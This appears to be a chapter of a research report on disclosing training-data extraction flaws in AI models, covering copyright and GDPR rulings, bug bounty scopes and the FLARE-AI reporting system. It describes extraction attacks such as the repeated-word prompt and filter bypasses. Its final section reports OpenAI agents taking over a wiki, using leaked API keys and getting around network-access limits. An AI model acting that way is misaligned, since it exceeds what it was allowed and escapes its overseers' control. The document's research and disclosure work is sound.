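On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's interface. They do not link this to their report, and companies often retire older models. On 9 December, when the 90 days ended, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026.

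The 2023 embargo gave one company time to block an unusual prompt. This time four companies were affected, and the researchers could extract book text from two of the models without an unusual prompt. A novelist might ask a chatbot to continue a draft dozens of times, so a company could not reject such requests without losing customers. It could still filter the output, but Gemini's existing filter had not stopped the researchers from recovering three-quarters of a Harry Potter book.

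The researchers in 2023 had described publication as safe, but Ahmed and colleagues published knowing that the attack still worked, which they considered responsible after the 90 days. Their decision is easier to defend for books than it would have been for phone numbers, because nobody needs to spend $120 to obtain a Harry Potter book. They repeat an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." They also kept the long copyrighted passages private and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

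For the same reason, the embargo probably did little to protect authors. An author whose book is in a model's weights may object to the copy itself, whether or not anyone extracts it. Whether the law recognizes that objection depends on whether the model contains a copy.

### Whether a model contains a copy

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work, with exceptions. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, a company might infringe that right just by storing the model.

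A German court reached this conclusion on 11 November 2025, while the four companies were still considering the researchers' report. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI argued, as Chambers describes it, that its models store no particular texts and only reflect statistical patterns.

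The Regional Court of Munich disagreed. It held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that both this and ChatGPT's output were reproductions under copyright law. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyze them, did not apply. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

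The same chamber developed its reasoning on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The chamber compared a model to an MP3 or JPEG file. These formats discard some detail and store the rest as numbers, from which a computer can rebuild something close to the original song or picture. A JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of it, even though nothing in the file looks like a photograph.

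The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a JPEG produces the same picture whenever someone opens it, while GEMA had to enter the same prompt 176 times to get its example of the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht". According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court answered that the model itself always gives the same result for the same input and internal state, and that the variation comes from a later step that selects among the possibilities.

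A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London ruled on a lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory) and that its weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

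The two courts heard different arguments and evidence, which helps explain why they seem to contradict each other about how models work. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The London court therefore did not have to weigh evidence of extraction like GEMA's. Its finding concerned a single image model, so the judgment is not a finding that no model memorizes.

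Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. The hearing, set for 10 November 2026, concerns the legal meaning of "infringing copy". A decision on that point might not settle how much a model can memorize.

The EU's highest court may eventually settle the question for its member states. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and that the chatbot had reproduced them. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). Gemini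 could have found the articles on the web while answering, in which case the text came from a search feature and not the model's weights.

An extraction test could have helped here, because if a model without web access reproduces hundreds of words of an article, it was almost certainly trained on that article. Szpunar did give a partly provisional view of training, concluding that it involves acts of reproduction, but his opinion does not bind the court.

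### Missing evidence in the American cases

American courts have so far concentrated on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, judges in two cases brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training a language model can be fair use. Both judges noted that the authors had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

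Ahmed and colleagues began to find such evidence two months later, but it would not have decided either case. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on famous novels, while the authors who sued would have needed to show that the models reproduced their own books. The results for *The Duchess War* show how little one author can infer from tests of another's book. Still, Anthropic's model could reproduce nearly all of *1984*, which makes it harder to assume that a company's safeguards will keep books out of its output.

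The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which had taken place in the United States, and rejected fair use. It explained that the American judges had seen no infringing output, whereas GEMA had produced recognizable copies of its songs. The Decoder, a technology news site, cautions against concluding that music models memorize and text models do not, since researchers have extracted well-known books from language models too.

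The current state of these cases is:

| Case | Decision so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI | The models contain copies of nine song lyrics | On appeal in Munich |
| GEMA v. Suno | The model contains copies of the musical works at issue | First-instance judgment, open to appeal |
| Getty v. Stability AI | The image model stores no copies of the photographs | Before the Court of Appeal in London |
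| Like Company v. Google | Adviser recommends leaving the training questions unanswered | Awaiting the EU court's judgment |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair use, but downloading pirated books was not | Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion in September 2025 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | Judgment for Meta on that question in June 2025 |

### Rare bugs and deliberate prompts

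A vendor can also accept that its model sometimes recites training text but dispute how much that matters. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI's January 2024 post, *OpenAI and journalism*, called this "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero." The company also said the newspaper seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts of the articles it wanted reproduced. The following month, OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the *Times* had simply used the products to look for evidence. The case was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published.

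"Rare" could describe how often memorized text appears in ordinary use, or how often it appears when someone deliberately tries to extract it. OpenAI may well be right that few ordinary conversations contain a memorized article. Nasr and colleagues also found very little memorized text in ChatGPT's output until they knew what to ask. But security researchers look for the worst that a determined user can do, so a low rate in ordinary use does little to address their concern. It is a better answer to the claim that a chatbot takes readers away from a newspaper, since few readers would work that hard to get an old article.

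Calling the problem a bug also implies that someone can record and fix it, but OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers doesn't make clear whether regurgitation would qualify for one.

The complaint about long excerpts is partly right. An ordinary reader would have no reason to enter most of an article as a prompt, and a model given that much text might predict a few of the remaining words without having memorized them. But no model could predict several paragraphs of a news story just from the paragraphs before them, so when a model reproduces that much, the long prompt does not weaken the evidence of memorization.

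Suno similarly argued that GEMA was responsible for the results because its prompts were complex and deliberately aimed at infringing copyright. The court called the prompts simple and open-ended and attributed the results to the model's training data and architecture, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). It had taken the same view of simple prompts in the OpenAI case, where it refused to shift liability to the user, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

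The Decoder questions the word "simple" because GEMA's prompts included each song's complete lyrics, title and style. These were a strong hint, but GEMA was suing over the music, and the prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's model had to supply those. By the rule that Cooper applies to text, the prompts did not contain what GEMA claimed the model had memorized.

The number of attempts did affect one part of the ruling. GEMA needed 176 identical prompts for one song, 124 for another and between 4 and 14 for each of the rest. German law has a right of "making available", which covers works that people can access at a time of their choosing. The court rejected the claim under this right, holding that a user who might have to ask 176 times cannot choose the time, but it upheld a claim under a broader right of communication to the public. It also found a significant effect on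 the market, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month, and even one close copy in every 176 attempts would result in many copies.

A rate of one in 176 can therefore help the vendor on one legal question and hurt it on another. Courts may need that rate, and a disclosure that gives only the best example omits it.

### When a model holds personal data

The dispute about what weights contain also arises in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. If a model is not anonymous, its weights count as personal data, and the people whose details are in them may have rights, such as asking the company to erase those details.

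Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, even if their output can contain some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position in its *Opinion 28/2024* that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

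- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by sending the model queries.

Regulators should consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the company chose its training data, whether it limited memorization, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

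Under this legal test, a published extraction attack can change how the law treats a model. Before August 2023, OpenAI might have cited ChatGPT's low score on the standard memorization test as evidence that its training data was safe. After the repeated-word attack cheaply extracted real people's contact details, it would be difficult to call such extraction very unlikely.

A filter helps with the second condition, because outsiders can reach a hosted model only through queries. It helps less with the first, because the company has the weights, and it hardly helps at all for an open model. The case for anonymity would be much stronger for VaultGemma, because Google trained it with differential privacy.

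The opinion also affects companies that use a model they did not train. If the AI company collected personal data illegally and the model still contains that data, a furniture shop that uses the model may have to show that it made reasonable inquiries. A public disclosure would give the shop something specific to ask about. In serious cases, regulators can order a company to delete a dataset or even the model, but vulnerability databases have no field for recording this remedy.

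### Whether extraction is a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads, among other things, to unauthorized disclosure of personal data or access to it. A company responsible for the data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless harm to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

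It is unclear whether an extraction attack qualifies. Suppose a stranger uses the repeated-word prompt and receives someone's email signature. The company had trained its model not to recite such text, and the stranger got past that protection, which sounds like a breach of security. The company could reply that nobody broke into its systems, that the model generated text as it always does, and that the signature came from a public web page. But whether the signature was once public mostly affects how much harm the disclosure does, not whether it happened, and the harm could still be serious if the person had taken the page down years ago to escape a stalker.

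An AI company might not know whose details its model had memorized until someone extracted them. The case would be easier if the company's servers had mixed up two customers' sessions, an ordinary confidentiality breach in an API, because the company could identify both customers from its records.

If extraction does count as a breach, the 72-hour deadline could fall inside a 90-day embargo, because the vendor may first become aware of the breach from a researcher's private report. This causes no conflict if the vendor tells only the regulator, but if the risk to people is high, it might also have to warn them while the researcher is still keeping the attack secret. The vendor could tell them that their details had leaked without revealing the prompt, though even that might give others a clue.

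A vendor could also argue that it need not notify anyone when the only person who extracted the data is a researcher who will delete it. This is reasonable if the vendor can show from its logs that nobody else used the attack. Nasr and colleagues do not mention OpenAI notifying regulators or the people whose details they extracted in 2023.

### Who is owed notice

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw has a duty to tell the vendor, who can fix it. People whose writing or phone numbers a model has memorized are neither vendors nor users, so the process has no obvious place for them. The only notices the researchers describe, in both 2023 and 2025, went to the makers of the models.

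There are practical reasons for this. A researcher who extracts the details of dozens of people would have to contact strangers using the leaked data. Some of it would be out of date, and some would belong to people with common names. The vendor is better placed to contact them because it can search the training data and its logs. A finder can still do it on a small scale, as the GPT-2 researchers did with one person.

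Authors are much easier to find, and those who learn that a model can reproduce their book can demand its removal from future training data, seek a licensing deal or sue. Anthropic agreed to its settlement with authors in September 2025, the month of the researchers' notice. The settlement concerned pirated copies, not Claude's output, but an author considering any agreement with an AI company would want to know what the company's model can reproduce.

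If researchers tell authors first, vendors might stop cooperating. A company that expects a lawsuit will send a researcher's report to its lawyers, who may advise it not to confirm anything. Researchers could also face pressure to favor one side. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the vendor first and the affected people when the embargo ends. People who can take some step to protect themselves would be told earlier, since 90 days is a long wait for someone whose home address a model gives out.

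### Disclosure as evidence

A report to a vendor describes a flaw and also fixes a date after which the vendor cannot claim that it did not know. The Munich court held that Suno, a music company, had been aware of memorization since at least a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues. That study, apparently the conference version of their work on GPT-2, concerned another company's text model and was five years old when the court used it against Suno.

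The same court relied on research in the OpenAI case, where, according to PwC, it accepted as known from computer science that models can contain training data. General research can support a finding about what is possible, but GEMA still had to show that the models in this case reproduced the songs at issue.

A private report is more specific. The 9 September 2025 notices to four companies identified specific versions of their models that could reproduce copyrighted books. If one of those companies kept selling its model unchanged, an author could argue that it did so knowingly. The vendor's reply can also matter. For example, when OpenAI confirmed Dropbox's findings, it acknowledged that its models could disclose training data.

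The Munich court reasoned that if developers cannot yet prevent memorization, the exception for text and data mining does not cover training on copyrighted works. A vendor that truthfully tells a researcher "we can filter this, but we cannot remove it" may therefore weaken its legal defense in Germany. This gives vendors a reason to say as little as possible about what they changed, which makes it harder for customers and researchers to learn what remains unfixed.

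The same research can help a defendant. OpenAI could cite the 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 and the effort needed to get past its safeguards. Any of the four companies could point out that most of the copyrighted books yielded little text. An author could answer that the measure leaves out passages shorter than 100 words, as well as thousands of words in which the models imitated a book's characters and plot. Copyright can protect more than exact wording, and the Munich judges in the Suno case asked only whether the songs were recognizable.

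Simmons & Simmons expect later cases to depend on expert evidence, on outputs that rights holders can reproduce without over-engineering, and possibly on developers' internal documents. Those documents could include a vendor's correspondence with the researchers who reported a flaw.

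## Where a flaw in a model can be reported, 2023 to 2026

Nasr and colleagues reported the repeated-word attack by sending OpenAI a draft of their paper, and Dropbox sent an email. Someone without contacts at OpenAI would more likely have tried its bug bounty programme. Companies use these programmes to pay outsiders who report security problems, and scope rules define which problems they accept. The rules matter even to researchers who do not want money, because they can also determine who reads a report, when the researcher may publish and whether the company promises not to sue.

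*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. The repeated-word attack is a good test of those policies because it harmed people's privacy but involved only a prompt and a reply.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, three months before Nasr noticed ChatGPT's strange response. It offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding (OpenAI, 2023), and Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, handled the reports.

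BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quotes OpenAI's rules, which put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. The rules also excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). OpenAI asked people to submit such problems through a separate form and did not pay for them.

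The general rule would have excluded the repeated-word attack. The researchers could have appealed to the exception, since the programme covered ChatGPT and the attack revealed real phone numbers. But they needed a huge collection of web text to show that the numbers were real, so the impact was hardly "directly verifiable". Bugcrowd would probably have directed them to the form.

Using the bounty could also have stopped them from publishing. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, OpenAI barred researchers from disclosing vulnerabilities they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" and argued that the public should know about problems a company chooses not to fix. Her argument fits the ChatGPT case because OpenAI blocked the prompts and apparently left the memorized text in the model.

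On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second programme, for problems that could cause harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities. For example, it covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It also covers model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, which would include the attacks on hidden reasoning that researchers reported later that year. Jailbreaks are still out of scope.

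The announcement does not mention training data. A finder could argue that memorized text is "proprietary information" because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, but the victim would then be OpenAI instead of the person whose phone number leaked. The finder would do better to report the leak under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case, if they provide a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

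This clause favors reports of exploits over reports of the vulnerabilities behind them. A finder could easily recommend blocking repeated words, but there is no known discrete step that removes all memorized text from a model's weights. A researcher who wanted the reward would therefore do better to describe one prompt and a filter for it than to explain that many other prompts might work.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe problems that the finder can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate. The repeated-word attack was consistent only over many prompts. Nobody could predict which prompt would produce a phone number, but anyone who sent several thousand could expect to get some.

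OpenAI pays much more for one kind of model behavior through its private OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, which offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biological safety tests. A jailbreak is not obviously easier to fix permanently than memorization, but OpenAI has decided in advance what counts as a successful one, so neither side has to argue about scope.

A company could set a similar challenge for extraction by planting canaries in its training data, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2018, and paying anyone who recovered one. The company could verify a claim immediately, and researchers would not have to collect real people's details to make their case. But the canaries would have to resemble the text the company was worried about, since models memorize some kinds of text more readily than others.

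### Google's rule on training data

Google (2023) published its criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October 2023, while the embargo on the repeated-word attack was still running. Unlike OpenAI's rules, they name training data extraction. Google accepts reports of attacks that reconstruct training text and leak "sensitive, non-public information". It excludes extraction of public or nonsensitive text and sends copyright complaints to another channel. The criteria would therefore exclude the Harry Potter text that Ahmed and colleagues later extracted from Gemini.

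If the repeated-word attack had worked on a Google product, a leaked phone number would clearly have been sensitive, but it is harder to say whether it would have been non-public. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that text came from the training data by finding it in public collections of web pages, which also showed that the text had been public. If a model produced text that had never been public, an outsider would have nothing to compare it with and might take it for a hallucination.

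Google could check both points because it has the training data, but the finder has to persuade the company to look. A finder might have the strongest case with text from a page that has since disappeared from the web, like some of the text that GPT-2 reproduced. The criteria do not specify whether such a page still counts as public.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which repeat the 2023 criteria, also require researchers to attack only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data. Researchers testing an email service can comply by opening two accounts and trying to break into one from the other. But they cannot arrange for a model to have memorized only their own details. Read literally, the rules forbid the experiments that would find leaked personal information, even though the rules allow reports of it.

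These rules set rewards from $100 to $13,337 based on an attack's likelihood and impact. Impact includes privacy violations and the number of users at risk, so the scale can account for how much data an attack exposes, which CVSS cannot. However, the people whose information is in the training data may not be Google's users.

On 6 October 2025, Google moved reports of AI problems into a separate bug bounty programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Two of its managers admitted that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear", TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products.

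According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data from its main AI products. The program also accepts reports of attacks that extract a model's parameters. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, which users can report through the products themselves.

The programme covers leaks of sensitive information "without user approval". This fits an attack that reads someone's inbox, because the inbox's owner is a user who can approve or refuse. It fits training data extraction less well, because a person whose address appeared on a web page in the training data may never have used the product. Under the published wording, a reviewer could either accept the repeated-word attack as a data leak or treat it as a problem with the model's content.

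### How the same attack fares under different names

Other companies' rules are less direct about where a flaw in a model can be reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counts Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla among the nine companies that most actively encourage reports about AI.

Anthropic asks for reports of any safety concerns about its model Claude, so it would probably accept a report of an extraction attack. But its bounty for model safety is open only to researchers it invites, according to Longpre and colleagues. Microsoft began accepting reports of model extraction and inversion in 2023. Inversion attacks recover information about a model's training data, so the repeated-word attack would probably qualify.

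Meta excludes problems that the finder cannot reproduce consistently, so it might reject a report of one successful prompt. A report of 15,000 generations with a leak rate should meet this requirement. Meta also sometimes pays less if the exposed material is "intentionally scrapable", which could apply to text from the public web.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts reports about any company's AI system and passes them on to the company. A finder whose report was turned down by OpenAI's bounty programme could have sent it to 0DIN instead, though only OpenAI could have acted on it.

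A finder can improve the odds by choosing the right description. The study counted how often company policies put each type of AI problem in or out of scope. A researcher could reasonably use any of the following names for the repeated-word attack:

| Description | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
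| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies are much more willing to accept a report that someone obtained data they should not have than a report that a model behaved badly, though the numbers are small and not all companies use these terms the same way. An experienced bug hunter would know to write "ChatGPT discloses personal data", but a member of the public who saw the same output might write "ChatGPT went strange when I asked it to repeat a word", and the company might file that report as a hallucination.

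### Why companies exclude model behavior

The study also collected companies' reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight companies cite a lack of demonstrable impact, seven describe the behavior as expected, five object that problems cannot be reproduced, and four consider the risk low. Two say they cannot patch the problem. OpenAI made this last argument in 2023, when it described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

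A company can use a report even if it has no complete repair, though OpenAI is right that a bounty works best when someone can fix the bug and close the report. OpenAI added a filter after the first report on repeated words and extended it within five days of the second. It could also have used both reports to decide what to test for in its next model. *Abuse Risks* concludes from statements like OpenAI's that companies are selling products they admit they may never be able to fix directly.

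Google has argued that jailbreaks affect only a user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first argument is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude and nobody else sees the result. It does not apply to training data extraction, which can expose the phone number of someone who does not know the conversation took place.

The study compares AI companies to the maker of a spell-checker. Nobody expects that maker to stop the tool from correcting an abusive letter, so perhaps AI companies should not have to answer for everything people do with their models. The comparison works for harmful text that a user could have written alone, but a model can also supply information that a spell-checker cannot, such as the address to send the letter to.

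The study also suggests a practical reason to keep AI reports separate. Ordinary bug reports may go to software engineers and AI reports to data scientists, who are better placed to change a model. However, the eight companies that accept AI reports only through a separate channel pay nothing for them. The eight include OpenAI and Dropbox, even though Dropbox's own engineers had reported a flaw of this kind.

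Companies that pay for reports of AI problems usually take them seriously. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI problems, 20 pay the same for them as for other vulnerabilities. Nine pay more for AI problems than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four pay less.

### Twelve reporting systems

A finder can also report a flaw to a coordinator or a public database. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compares 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Each form has between 7 and 53 fields. The table shows seven of the systems.

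| System | Whose products it covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | OpenAI's | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI programme | Google's | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Anyone's | No | 9 | 10 |
| AVID | Anyone's | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
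| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | No | 15 | 53 |

OpenAI's security bounty is one of the nine systems that allow public disclosure, which suggests the company had relaxed its 2023 ban by the time of the survey. In its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI asks finders to keep quiet until there is a "solution or sufficient mitigation", after which it will agree on a timeline with them. This differs from a 90-day embargo because the date depends on the company's progress. If a filter counts as sufficient mitigation, the finder could publish while the model still contains the memorized text.

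The figure for coordination is also less encouraging than it looks, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues had to notify the makers of several other models themselves. Someone with less time might have told only OpenAI, and the other developers might not have learned of the flaw.

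Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about existing reporting channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. People who do not know where to report a flaw often post it on social media. The people who receive reports consider whether a flaw is already public critical for deciding what to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question. In the ChatGPT case, the trigger had been on Reddit since May but nobody had publicly recognized the output as training data, so the answer would have been complicated.

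### FLARE-AI and shared reports

FLARE-AI is Longpre and colleagues' attempt to let a finder write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
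2. If the report involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
3. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.
4. FLARE-AI produces a file that people and computers can both read. The reporter can download it and do nothing more.
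5. The reporter can also choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report to them by email or directly to their systems.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models the reporter names. If Ahmed and colleagues had used it for their book experiments, they could have entered Claude, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Grok and notified all four developers at once. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy of the report, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that an attacker could break into.

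An embargo would require some care because the possible recipients include public databases. The design therefore gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information, and it includes a field for the reporter's publication plans. The reporter still has to trust each recipient, and every additional one makes an early leak more likely.

Evidence of extraction can also expose personal details. A finder may need to show OpenAI a real phone number to prove the extraction, but sending it to ten organizations would spread the information the report is meant to protect. FLARE-AI scans free text for personal information, which could catch this mistake. For child abuse material, some of the experts suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and giving developers a report with the material removed. Researchers could do something similar with phone numbers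 by sending them only to the company that trained the model and telling everyone else how many they had found.

Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about the attack that extracted the last layer of OpenAI's models. It shows how much depends on the reporter. The sample marks the flaw as having already caused harm, although Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. It also names only an OpenAI model, though Google's API was vulnerable too. FLARE-AI would have no basis for suggesting Google unless the reporter knew this and added a Google model.

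When the paper appeared, FLARE-AI was available as a public demo, and several organizations had committed to receiving reports through it. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting flaws they had previously found. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or faster repairs.

### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

FLARE-AI accepts reports of anything that allows a policy violation, not only security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues took this broad definition of a flaw partly from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, and from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper Longpre led in 2025.

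The broader term makes extraction much easier to classify. A finder would not have to show that anyone had attacked the model or that harm had occurred. Memorization could count as a flaw because it allows a privacy violation, whatever prompt produces the text. The Reddit user who received a dog breeder's web page in response to the letter A could have reported it without knowing whether the page was real.

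At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, McGregor and others tried out a form of flaw disclosure. Participants received model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it should behave, and had to show with statistically valid evidence that the model departed from them. An independent panel settled disputes, as Longpre and colleagues describe.

Under these rules, the outcome of a report about an extraction attack would depend on what the developer had written about the model. If a chatbot's model card says that the chatbot will not reveal personal information from its training data, a finder who extracts phone numbers in a known share of replies has a strong case. If the card instead says that the model sometimes reproduces training text, the same evidence only confirms that warning. A developer could therefore avoid reports by making its documentation vague or pessimistic.

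Even so, a pessimistic card would have been useful in 2023. The furniture shop could have read that its chatbot might recite addresses from the web and then decided whether to add a filter, though the warning itself would not have helped the people at those addresses.

The requirement for statistical evidence is easier to meet for a common leak than for a rare one. The leak rate that Nasr and colleagues measured would satisfy any reasonable panel, but someone who found a single leaked phone number could hardly show that it was part of a pattern.

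CERT/CC has been more conservative and still handles vulnerabilities, though its staff have published lessons from applying coordinated disclosure to AI cases. Its main advantage for extraction cases is its experience with problems that affect several vendors at once. The broad definition of a vulnerability that its staff gave in 2021 could also cover memorization. But Longpre and colleagues point out two obstacles for any process borrowed from software: a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and a company can change a hosted model without users noticing, leaving outsiders unable to reproduce the flaw.

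One objection to broader reporting is that many similar reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. Security researchers raised this problem with Longpre and colleagues and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Such software would need careful design, because it could easily have discarded Dropbox's prompt as a duplicate of the repeated-word attack, although the prompt exposed a gap in OpenAI's filter.

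Another objection is that "flaw" is too vague. Longpre and colleagues accept that deciding what to report involves value judgments about how AI should behave. One person may see a recited poem as a copyright violation and another as a correct answer. With a broad form, someone can at least make that decision after reading the report, rather than in advance through a narrow scope rule. But people have to read every report, and a small company may not have enough of them.

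### Legal protection for researchers

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others.

Extraction researchers need this protection because ordinary terms of use can forbid their methods. For example, OpenAI's 2023 ban on automated data extraction could have covered the scripts researchers needed to measure how often ChatGPT leaked training data.

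A safe harbor usually depends on following the program's rules, so a narrow scope can weaken it. If a company excludes model behavior from its bounty, researchers may not know whether the safe harbor covers experiments on that behavior. The company could remove this doubt by protecting good-faith research on all its models, including research it does not intend to pay for.

Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it, not data protection regulators, authors, or the people whose details appear in the output. A researcher in the EU who stores thousands of extracted phone numbers may have to comply with the GDPR, whatever OpenAI has agreed to. Researchers can reduce this risk by counting personal details without keeping them, but they may then have less evidence if the company disputes the result.

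In the United States, the Copyright Office grants security research limited exemptions from the ban on bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues consider further safe harbors essential. They warn that better reporting forms will not settle who is liable when the evidence is illegal to possess.

Companies face a different legal risk, since a plaintiff could use the reports they receive as evidence. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow scope for reports, even if its engineers want them.

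### OpenAI's reports on its own models

Companies also discover flaws that no outsider could report. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it would disclose some of these flaws, after a group of researchers revealed an episode the company had not made public.

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers where OpenAI's AI agents had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

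OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The voluntary framework covers which examples OpenAI will report, how its disclosure process works and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

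Along with the framework, OpenAI released six reports on behavior it had observed over the previous six months. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, the reports describe models that used leaked API keys, uploaded data to public places and got around limits on their network access. An API key works like a password for a program, and GitHub is a site where developers share code.

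Unlike an ordinary vulnerability report, the OpenAI reports describe things that models did without an outside attacker, in some cases during training. Readers cannot repeat a training run inside OpenAI to check these accounts. Nasr and colleagues described a weakness that other people could exploit, and gave the prompt, the model version and the leak rate. When OpenAI blocked repeated words, journalists and Dropbox's engineers could try the prompts and see what had changed.

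OpenAI has better evidence than an outsider would, because it can examine its own logs and training data. But it also decides what to investigate and publish, and it has more to lose from an embarrassing report than an independent researcher does. The wiki episode came to light because the agents had posted on someone else's website, where outsiders could find the posts.

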